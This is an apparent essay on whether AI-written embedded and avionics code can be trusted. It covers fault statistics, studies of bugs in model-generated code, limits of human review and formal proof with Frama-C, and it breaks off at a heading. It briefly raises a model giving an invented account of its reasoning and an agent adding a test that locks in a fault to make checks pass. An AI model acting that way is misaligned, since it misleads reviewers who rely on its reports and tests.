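Airliner makers have to show that a catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, will occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini estimated that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a single critical system over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

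Engineers calculate this figure for a whole system from the rates at which its pumps, sensors and wires break. They have records for such parts, and they can add a second pump in case the first breaks. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement excludes software faults.

Software does not wear out. A fault is present in every copy from the first day, and the same input in the same state produces the same failure each time. Butler and Finelli point out that in this sense software is either correct or incorrect, and that its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. An engineer could still assign a program a failure rate, but nobody could test for long enough to confirm a rate as low as an airliner needs.

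DO-178C therefore attaches no failure rate to its levels. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". By contrast, IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the strictest level, though it concedes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, a company that merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

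### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known data on how widely faults differ in how often they cause failures come from IBM. In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of nine large software systems over many years of customer use, to find out whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. *Software Metrics Programs* reports that the results were similar for all nine systems. About 34% of the known faults caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Fewer than 2% caused a failure more than once every five years, but these faults caused most of the failures that users saw.

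Few later studies can match these data. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that most fault records don't include how much the software was used, but IBM had usage figures because it charged customers for machine time. The data come from large IBM programs written by people decades before code models existed, so the percentages may not hold for AI-written C in a car.

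A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of running is usually harmless in a single computer, but it causes several failures a year when a million cars have it. If each car runs 400 hours a year, together they run for about 46,000 years every year and have about nine failures. A manufacturer that ran ten test cars day and night for a year would have a 0.2% chance of seeing the failure.

The same pattern appears when a team removes faults one by one. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers corrected a program each time it failed. After the first correction, the program still failed on 98% of inputs. The second correction lowered this to 11% and the third to 0.26%, but the next three together lowered it only to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the reliability of a flight system and calculated that the team would have to remove 23 faults, and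 that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Testers had to increase the total running time nearly twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long.

All these figures are for software running on whatever inputs it happens to receive. Testers can do better by choosing the inputs, and some faults that rarely cause a failure are easy to find by other means. For example, road tests would probably miss the 8-bit counter, but a compiler warning exposes it.

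Other faults go unnoticed unless someone thinks of the right case. Amrollahi and colleagues cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which looks up an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The code found the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two. On lists of more than about a billion items, the sum could overflow, meaning that it exceeded the largest number its type can hold. The fault lasted nearly a decade because the code looked right and nobody tested it on a long enough list. A tester who had thought of overflow could have found it in minutes. The faults that reach the product are mostly like this one, in that they seldom cause a failure and nobody who checks the code thinks of them.

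### What reviewers leave behind

To illustrate the effect on a review with invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 80% of obvious faults, such as the small counter, and 10% of subtle ones, such as the flickering sensor. An older code model writes a program with 90 obvious and 10 subtle faults. A stronger model writes the same program with 9 of each.

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | Caught | Share caught | Escaped |
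|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 10 | 73 | 73% | 27 |
| Stronger model | 9 | 9 | 8 | 45% | 10 |
| Stronger model, three times the code | 27 | 27 | 24 | 45% | 30 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, so their catch rate falls from 73% to 45% only because the mix of faults has changed. For the same program, the stronger model is clearly better, since 10 faults escape instead of 27. But if the company uses it to write three times as much code, slightly more faults escape than before.

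A company that overlooks the change in the mix will underestimate how many faults remain in its product. Its reviewers now find 8 faults where they used to find 73. If the company assumes that they still catch 73%, it will estimate that 3 faults have escaped, when the true number is 10. Under ISO 26262, the same mistake could lead it to keep claiming high confidence in detecting the model's errors when that claim is no longer justified.

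Adding reviews narrows the gap between the two models. If a second team with the same catch rates then reviews both programs, about 12 faults escape from the older model's program and 8 from the stronger model's. After several more rounds, hardly any obvious faults remain in either, and the stronger model's program has only slightly fewer subtle ones. In a process with many layers of checking, a model that improves in this way mainly saves reviewers work. The example also assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive, but people tend to miss things they rarely see.

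### Fewer faults and better checkers

The numbers above depend on the assumption that subtle faults fall only from 10 to 9 while obvious ones fall by 90%. If the stronger model cut both kinds by 90%, reviewers would still catch 73% and fewer than 3 faults would escape. Even with three times the code, only about 8 would escape.

Checkers are improving as well. In the last row of the table, raising the share of subtle faults that reviewers catch from 10% to 20% would be enough to bring the number of escaped faults back to 27. Better analysis tools, proofs or AI reviewers might well achieve that, unless they miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. A company could also write no more code than before, although Stellantis and Boeing have both cited speed as a benefit.

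A result by Bishop and Bloomfield, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, gives a more general reason to welcome fewer faults. If a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it has not yet appeared after t hours of use is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. It therefore adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This contribution peaks at 1/(et), when λ equals 1/t, because a fault with a much higher rate has probably appeared already and one with a much lower rate adds little. If a program started with N faults and the team removes each one when it appears, the expected failure rate after t hours is at most N/(et).

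Halving the number of faults halves this limit, whatever the mix of faults. After 10,000 hours of use, the limit is about one failure per 1,000 hours with 27 faults and one per 2,700 hours with 10. This is a useful gain for software that needs only moderate reliability. But even a program with a single fault would need 42,000 years of use before the limit fell to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so a better model can make software safer without making it possible for the software's maker to show by testing that it is safe enough.

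### Data on AI-written code

If subtle faults decline more slowly than obvious ones as models improve, the remaining faults will be harder to find on average. There is little data on whether subtle faults do decline more slowly, especially in C and embedded code.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covers 126 studies up to June 2026, gives the argument some support. From GPT-2 to GPT-4o, low-level faults became less common and logical faults more prominent. The survey cautions against relying too heavily on this trend, because researchers report more kinds of fault for the models they study most. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and only 4% of the studies deal with C, compared with 48% for Python.

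Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, offer actual counts. Seven models attempted 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, and the team classified 86,726 programs that would not compile or that crashed. These are the compilation errors of three of the models in C++:

| Error | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4.1-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import (a forgotten line that loads a library) | 1,331 (54%) | 198 (57%) | 1 (1%) |
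| Incompatible types | 569 (23%) | 49 (14%) | 30 (29%) |
| Errors outside the named categories | 32 (1%) | 14 (4%) | 15 (15%) |
| All errors | 2,486 | 347 | 102 |

From the first model to the last, the total fell by 96% and the most trivial error almost vanished. The unclassified errors fell only by about half, so their share rose from 1% to 15%. The argument predicts this kind of shift, but a compiler catches these errors anyway, and an agent with access to one would fix most of them before a reviewer saw the code. The study also leaves out programs that run normally but give a wrong answer, as both versions of the warning-lamp function do. It did find that the models often omitted basic input checks, which is closer to the flickering sensor example.

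The best recent evidence on wrong answers comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). For the study, coding agents running 23 different models wrote a function that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, using the specification from a well-known 1986 experiment. Forty-eight of the programs passed a screening of 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 21 of the 48 failed at least once.

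The most common fault caused about 419 failures per million inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and exposing the fault with 95% confidence would take about 7,200. The function has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

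The same experiment also supports the objection. The programmers in 1986 were university students who worked from the same specification and had to pass the same kind of screening. Their programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, according to Butler and Finelli. The agents' programs averaged 387, and none of the 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the screening failed on any input. But a million runs without a failure is only modest evidence that an embedded controller is reliable. By the 3/p rule, it excludes only failure rates above 3 per million inputs, and a controller that runs 100 times a second processes a million inputs in under three hours. The programs were written in Python, Rust and Pascal, so the experiment also leaves out errors specific to C.

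*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested 17 models on 156 tasks in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. No model solved more than 148, and together they solved 150. Some functional errors disappeared when the same model made several attempts, but others persisted and only a better model could correct them. Persistent errors are harder to catch, because a company that generates the code several times and compares the results will see the same mistake each time. With so few tasks left unsolved, the test set provides little evidence of how the next models will fail.

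For C, the figures come mostly from small or old models. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) tested CodeLlama 7B, a 2023 model, on 5,000 programming tasks chosen for weaknesses that matter in embedded systems. The model produced security defects in 49% of cases. After the researchers fed reports from analysis tools back to it, the rate fell to 19%, and the number of errors reported by the static analyser CodeQL fell by 84%. But CodeQL was also one of the tools that guided the repairs, so the 84% measures how well the process removes faults that CodeQL can detect, not how many others remain.

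Studies confirm that hard-to-find faults occur in AI-written embedded code. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) reports memory errors and race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two tasks. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) examined AI-written programs that put machine learning on small devices and found that many failures "remain silent or hard to trace". Neither paper establishes whether such faults make up a growing share of all faults.

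The data fit the claim that trivial faults disappear first, but they do not show how fast the subtle ones decline. No public study appears to track faults in C code for controllers across model generations. Companies such as Valeo and AUMOVIO could probably produce one if they record which model wrote each piece of code and whether its faults were found in review, in testing or on the road.

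## The case for independent human review under the present rules

DO-178C and ISO 26262 assume that whoever writes the code will make mistakes. An engineer in their first job may write Level A flight software, because other people trace it to the requirements, review it and test it before it flies. Defenders of the present rules would replace that engineer with a code model and change nothing else. EASA's position on independently verified output comes close to this view.

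Reviewers also know things that appear in neither the code nor the requirements. An engineer who has repaired trucks knows that connectors work loose, and may ask what the steering-fluid warning does when the signal drops out. After a review, at least one named person has also read the code and can answer for it.

The case for human review depends on what share of the faults in AI-written code reviewers catch. The evidence that reviewers find faults comes mostly from code that people wrote, and a model's faults may be rarer and, on average, harder to see.

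### How a formal inspection runs

Michael Fagan introduced the formal inspection at IBM and described it in a 1976 paper. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists its steps as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. A moderator checks that the code is ready and picks a small team. The author explains the design, and each member then studies the code alone. At the inspection meeting, someone other than the author paraphrases the code aloud, a few lines at a time, and the others interrupt when they suspect a fault. The team records faults without discussing fixes. The author then corrects the code, and the moderator confirms that every correction is in place.

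The paraphrasing is meant to stop people from skimming. In the steering-fluid function, the reader would have to paraphrase the `else` branch as something like "if the reading is anything but low, start counting again". A colleague might then ask what else the reading can be, which would lead them to discuss the missing signal. Someone who reads the same line silently is more likely to assume that `else` means the fluid is fine.

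Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the known faults in a trial at the insurer Aetna. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* gives a typical detection rate of 60% for formal code inspections, with a range of 45% to 70%, and only 25% for informal reviews. These percentages leave out faults that nobody has found yet, so the true rates are probably lower.

Most software teams now use informal review, in which a colleague reads a change on screen and approves it or asks for corrections. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older study in which 77% of the issues that reviewers raised concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and only 23% concerned what it did. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which found that reviews there did not find deep errors in logic and were useful mainly for sharing knowledge and keeping the code tidy.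 A safety project that reviews code against a checklist and its requirements should do better.

The overview is less useful when an AI wrote the code. A human author can explain why the counter resets when a reading is missing, or admit they never considered it. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, point out that a model's account of its reasoning may be invented. The engineer who wrote the prompt may not know why the counter resets either.

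### What the AUMOVIO study measured

*Generation and Verification*, the October 2026 study by Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, is the closest look so far at human checking of AI-written automotive code. The coding assistant in the study has three tools. "Generate" writes the body of a function from its documentation and requirements, "edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks any code against a set of rules. The assistant can call all three itself, but the team also let developers run "verify" whenever they like, because a check the assistant can skip is not reliable.

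The team collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and held back 822 of them, 574 in C and 248 in C++, to test the models. Each model received a function's documentation, the text of its requirements and the rules, and wrote its own version. Automatic checkers then counted rule violations, both in these versions and in the code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed. The coding rules cover matters such as checking a pointer (a stored memory address) before using it, and the architecture rules cover how modules fit together. These are the average violations per function:

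| Author | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on AUMOVIO code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, without near-duplicate examples | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
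| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The engineers' C code, which runs in production vehicles, scored worse than every model's code, but this does not mean that it is worse. If one function confirms that a pointer is valid before passing it to a second function, an engineer who knows this will leave the check out of the second. The checkers only match patterns in the text and cannot follow the pointer between functions, so they count a violation. The models repeat every check in each function and score well, but in an embedded controller the extra branches take up memory and make the worst-case execution time harder to analyse.

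The models were also given the coding rules when they wrote the code. In C++, where the rules depend more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest violations. The team didn't compile or test the generated functions or check them against their requirements, so a function with no violations could still be wrong, for example by resetting its counter at every missing reading.

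Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own production work for two weeks and answered a survey. They gave it 3.89 out of 5 overall. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time. "Verify" was the most-used tool, with four mentions against three each for "generate" and "edit". Four developers used the assistant daily and four rarely. Nobody logged how often they ran the checks or how much generated code they rewrote before accepting it. The pilot is decent evidence that engineers in this field want to check AI-written code themselves, but it did not measure how many faults they find.

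### How many faults people find

Several recent experiments have measured this, though with ordinary programmers and Python code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people built small functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

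Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct, as they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault.

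A company might try to save effort by having a model write short statements about what the code must do and asking people to review only those. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on this task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at a certain point, in this case about a function's result. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance, and they were equally confident about both.

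One assertion from the same research shows why this is hard. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model's assertion uses `i != j` to avoid comparing a number with itself, but this compares values instead of positions, so it skips every pair of equal numbers. If the list contains 5 twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, and the assertion may wrongly reject that answer. Adding a plain-language explanation to an assertion did not help participants judge it. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and they left participants more confident than no explanation did.

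Reviewers behave somewhat differently when told that a model wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at complex code for up to 60% longer when it had the label, but their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. The team did not measure how many faults participants found.

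*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) found some prejudice against AI. The 125 participants, mostly master's students, chose between two security fixes and were then falsely told that a person had written one of them. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information. A reviewer who distrusts AI may check the code more carefully, but may also reject good code for no technical reason.

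No controlled study appears to have tested trained inspectors using a safety checklist on AI-written C code. Such inspectors would probably do better than 39%, given how much better the advanced programmers did than the beginners. But the advanced group had only seven people, and they still missed 43% of the faults.

### Rare faults and automation bias

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals miss rare targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists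 and 95% for baggage screeners.

Reading code is slower and involves more reasoning than searching an image, so the percentages may not carry over. If they did, better models would still leave fewer faults in the product. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 functions. If 500 are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of those, 35 faulty functions get through. If a stronger model leaves 10 faulty and reviewers miss 30%, 3 get through. But reviewers would then catch 70% of faulty functions instead of 93%, and fewer still if the remaining faults are more subtle.

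Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar with code. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that alertness can fade within minutes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's judgment and stop looking for contrary evidence. Tufano and colleagues inserted 48 issues, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors, into small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Some developers started from a ChatGPT review that named 42% of the issues on average. They reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without a review. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and added little, and their own comments clustered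 around the lines it had flagged. When the team supplied a review that named every inserted issue and presented it as AI-written, developers usually reported all the issues.

The ChatGPT reviews in that experiment came from GPT-4, and current models would probably identify more of the issues. But adding a human reviewer to an AI one gains little if the human mostly repeats the AI's findings. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the automated one. A safety team could adopt this rule with almost no extra effort, though it would not save any time.

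### Review when output doubles

The best data on workload come from a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes proposed per developer roughly doubled. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

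| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with written comments from a human | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Because volume rose and human review fell, about nine times as many changes went in without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, as before the order, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and they handled the extra work by approving more of it without comment.

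Developers later reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes. This is reassuring about faults that break something soon after release, but reverts are a poor measure of escaped faults because developers revert a change when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. A fault that appears only when a connector is loose and a fluid tank is empty would cause no reverts for years. He and his colleagues caution that reverts miss defects and incidents, and treat the figure only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

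The company sells customer-support software, and an aircraft supplier could not let a third of its Level A changes skip human review. But the same pressure could make the supplier's reviews hastier, and an auditor could not easily tell how carefully anyone had read the code. Formal inspections would be affected most. An agent can write 10,000 lines in a day, and four people inspecting them together at 100 lines an hour would need 400 person-hours, not counting preparation.

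Other workplaces don't all show the same decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an analysis of open-source AI projects in which people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap.

### Ways to help reviewers

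Defenders of human review can reply that these problems have remedies. The simplest is to make changes smaller. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. In a pilot for their experiment, Kaufman and Murali found that people began to lose focus after ten assertions. A company could limit the size of a change and the length of a review session. But some faults are visible only when several pieces of code are read together. A reviewer who sees just one of AUMOVIO's functions can't tell whether its caller has already checked the pointer.

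Reviewers could also spend more time where a fault would do the most harm. Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners to design a review tool for large AI-written changes. The tool starts with an overview of the change, then rates the risk of each file and line, and then splits the change into the smallest pieces that still compile and pass their tests. In the practitioners' sketches, a line counts as riskier if developers have rarely changed it. An AI "judge" also marks parts of the code red, yellow or green.

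Of the 43 professionals who watched an animation of the tool and filled in a survey, 72% said they would use it and 63% expected it to save effort. The team had discarded another 54 responses because language models had apparently written them. Nobody tested whether the tool helps people find faults. Developers in the earlier experiment followed ChatGPT's comments closely, so reviewers would probably pay little attention to anything marked green. Rating code by its past changes also suits embedded software poorly, because newly generated code has no history. A safety team might do better to mark code by safety level and highlight every place where the code handles a missing or implausible signal.

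Rotating reviewers is a third option. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Shorter shifts and fresh reviewers should help, but less so if alertness fades after a single correct piece of code. A new reviewer also may not know how the truck's sensors fail.

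A company can also seed faults by inserting some on purpose and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. Seeding makes faults more common, which directly addresses the low-prevalence effect, and it lets the company measure its reviewers' catch rate. Evidence that it makes people search better is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also caused more false alarms. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

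The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some encouragement. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had turned out, and fixed 51% in the second half. Practice may explain part of the gain. The seeded faults would have to be subtle, because a reviewer who keeps finding planted 8-bit counters learns to look for them. Someone would also have to remove every seeded fault before release.

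### The argument for not reading the code

Some engineers would stop reading the code altogether. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code, announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". He argued that reading it would lose him the productivity the agents offer. He relied instead on constraints such as unit tests, coverage targets and mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the code to see whether the tests detect them, and had "very high confidence" in the result. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) reports that by October he had retreated from this approach to some extent. Seemann has some sympathy for the original idea, because reading code never caught every fault either, but warns that the most common mistake in testing is failing to write a test.

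The steering-fluid function shows the limits of such constraints. A mutation tool might change the condition `level == LOW` to `level != OK`, so that a missing reading counts as low. Tests that use only LOW and OK readings would still pass, and the tool would report that they had not detected the change. That report is a clue to the flickering-sensor fault. A person investigating it would ask what the function should do when a reading is missing, but an agent told to close the gap might just add a test that expects the counter to reset. The tests would then fail if someone fixed the fault.

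Monperrus makes the academic case against compulsory human review. He argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives false assurance while the queue of unreviewed changes grows. He would have independent agents review most changes, but keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. Those exceptions would cover most safety-critical embedded software. Seemann likewise expects courts to hold the person who signed off on the release responsible, because a judge cannot send a language model to prison.

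## The case for mathematical proof

Reviewers miss faults and testers can try only some of the inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input a function could receive. Supporters of proof propose that the code model write a proof along with its code, and that a small, trusted program check the proof. If the check succeeds, they argue, it doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof.

### A proof that travels with the code

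The computer scientist George Necula proposed this arrangement in 1997 and named it proof-carrying code. He imagined an operating system that receives a program from a stranger, along with a proof that the program obeys the system's safety rules, for example that it never touches memory belonging to other programs. The stranger has to find the proof, which can be hard. The operating system only has to confirm that each step follows from the steps before it, which a short program can do quickly. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

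A company can treat a code model as an untrusted programmer. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because made-up steps do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather see a proof of AI-written code than have people review it, and he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs".

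Cost has kept proof out of most software. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If language models can write them, a company could afford to prove far more of its software.

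Companies that sell verification make the same case. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* presented GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with proofs in SPARK, a version of Ada restricted so that tools can reason about it. AdaCore promises that the product "proves every line". Galois, a verification research and engineering company, is more critical of the field in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. It agrees that AI makes proofs plentiful, but complains that a proof made in one system is usually useless in another. Both companies would profit if more engineers adopted proof, and Galois also wants to build the missing connections between systems.

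### A contract for the warning counter

To prove anything about a function, engineers first write its contract, which states what the function may assume and what it must guarantee. For C, they can use the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL). They write ACSL inside comments, so the compiler ignores it. Here is the counting part of the repaired steering-fluid function with a contract above it:

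```c
static uint16_t low_cycles = 0;

/*@ requires low_cycles <= 300;
    assigns  low_cycles;
    ensures  level == LOW ==> low_cycles == \min(\old(low_cycles) + 1, 300);
    ensures  level != LOW ==> low_cycles == 0;
*/
void count_low(fluid_t level)
{
    if (level == LOW) {
        if (low_cycles < 300) { low_cycles++; }
    } else {
        low_cycles = 0;
    }
}
```

The `requires` line is the assumption that the counter is no higher than 300 when the function starts. The `assigns` line lists the only variable the function may change. The two `ensures` lines are the guarantees that a LOW reading raises the counter by one, up to a maximum of 300, and that any other reading sets it to zero. Whole numbers in a contract have no upper limit, so `\old(low_cycles) + 1` never wraps around to zero.

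### From the contract to a solver

Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C, has a component called WP that tries to prove such contracts. WP stands for weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that must hold before a piece of code runs for the desired result to hold afterwards. The tool starts from the guarantees at the end of the function and works backwards, one statement at a time. This function needs only two rules:

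- For an assignment `x = e`, take the desired result and write `e` wherever `x` appears.
- For `if (b) S else T`, the weakest precondition of `S` must hold whenever `b` is true, and that of `T` whenever `b` is false.

Let n be the counter's value when the function starts. After a LOW reading, the desired result is low_cycles = min(n + 1, 300). A 16-bit number goes from 65,535 back to 0, so the statement `low_cycles++` really assigns (low_cycles + 1) mod 65,536. By the first rule, that expression takes the place of low_cycles in the desired result. The second rule adds the conditions under which each branch runs. This leaves three statements, called proof obligations, which must hold for every n from 0 to 300:

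| Reading and counter | Proof obligation |
|---|---|
| LOW, n below 300 | (n + 1) mod 65,536 = min(n + 1, 300) |
| LOW, n equal to 300 | n = min(n + 1, 300) |
| Any other reading | 0 = 0 |

WP passes the obligations to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. Here, the solver searches for an n that breaks an obligation. No such n exists, because both sides equal n + 1 in the first row, where n + 1 is at most 300, and both sides equal 300 in the second.

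With the original 8-bit counter, the first obligation becomes (n + 1) mod 256 = min(n + 1, 300). For n = 255 the left side is 0 and the right side is 256, so the proof fails. Engineers who see the value 255 can tell at once what went wrong.

A tester could also have tried all 301 starting values of this counter. But a function with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. A solver can often check such a function for all inputs in seconds, because it works with formulas instead of trying the values one by one.

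The contract describes a single call, but the requirement covers 3 seconds, or 300 calls, so engineers need one more argument. The counter starts at 0 and every call leaves it between 0 and 300, so the assumption in the contract holds each time. Each LOW reading adds one until the counter reaches 300, so after 300 LOW readings in a row the counter must be at 300. A tool can check this argument too, if someone writes it in a formal language.

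The proof does not catch the flickering-sensor fault in the code, because the last line of the contract requires a reset after any reading other than LOW, including a missing one.

### Bounded model checking and abstract interpretation

WP uses deductive proof, which can establish almost any property an engineer can state. But someone has to write the contracts, and loops need extra annotations that specify what remains true on every pass. Two other methods need less preparation.

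Bounded model checking follows a program for a fixed number of steps. According to *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of one such tool by a team that includes its lead developer, the tool unrolls the program k times, adds the negation of the property the program should have, and uses a solver to search for inputs that satisfy the resulting formula. Any solution is a set of inputs that makes the program violate the property. Suppose the property is that the steering-fluid counter never goes down after a LOW reading. The 8-bit counter first violates this on the 256th call, so the tool misses the fault if it unrolls 100 calls but finds it if it unrolls 300.

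A result with no violations normally covers only the first k steps. ESBMC can extend it to all later steps with k-induction, which also shows that if the property has held for k steps in a row, it must hold on the next one.

Abstract interpretation calculates a range for each variable that includes every value the variable could have. For the 8-bit counter, the range is 0 to 255, so the comparison with 300 can never be true and an analyser can report that the lamp never lights. For the 16-bit counter, a precise enough analysis gives 0 to 300 and shows that it cannot overflow. This method needs no contract and can handle very large programs. But the ranges may include values that never occur, which leads to false alarms, and the method mostly establishes general properties such as the absence of overflow or division by zero. It cannot determine that the lamp should light after 3 seconds rather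 than 5.

### The trusted base

A proof shows what it appears to show only if its trusted base, meaning everything it relies on, is correct. In proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, a small core program checks every step, so people have to trust only a small part of the software. Kleppmann's argument fits these systems well.

It fits Frama-C less well. WP has to translate C into formulas correctly, and the solvers have to answer correctly. Both are large programs, and in normal use no small checker checks their answers. Their developers have tested them for years, so they are probably far more reliable than new AI-written code, but a fault in one of them could make a false proof succeed.

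A proof about C source code also depends on the compiler, which turns that code into instructions for the processor. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that it translates programs correctly. However, Galois counts dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C and related matters such as memory, so it may not be possible to combine a proof about a program with a proof about its compiler. The program also depends on the hardware, and the proof of the warning counter does not show that the function finishes within its share of the 10-millisecond cycle or that the processor has no defect.

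The gap is wider when a model writes its own mathematical description of the software and proves properties of that description. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, had a model describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, which led to 16 code changes that fixed faults. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find faults. They point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a mistake in the Lean description could hide a fault in the real program.

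### Two truck modules at Scania

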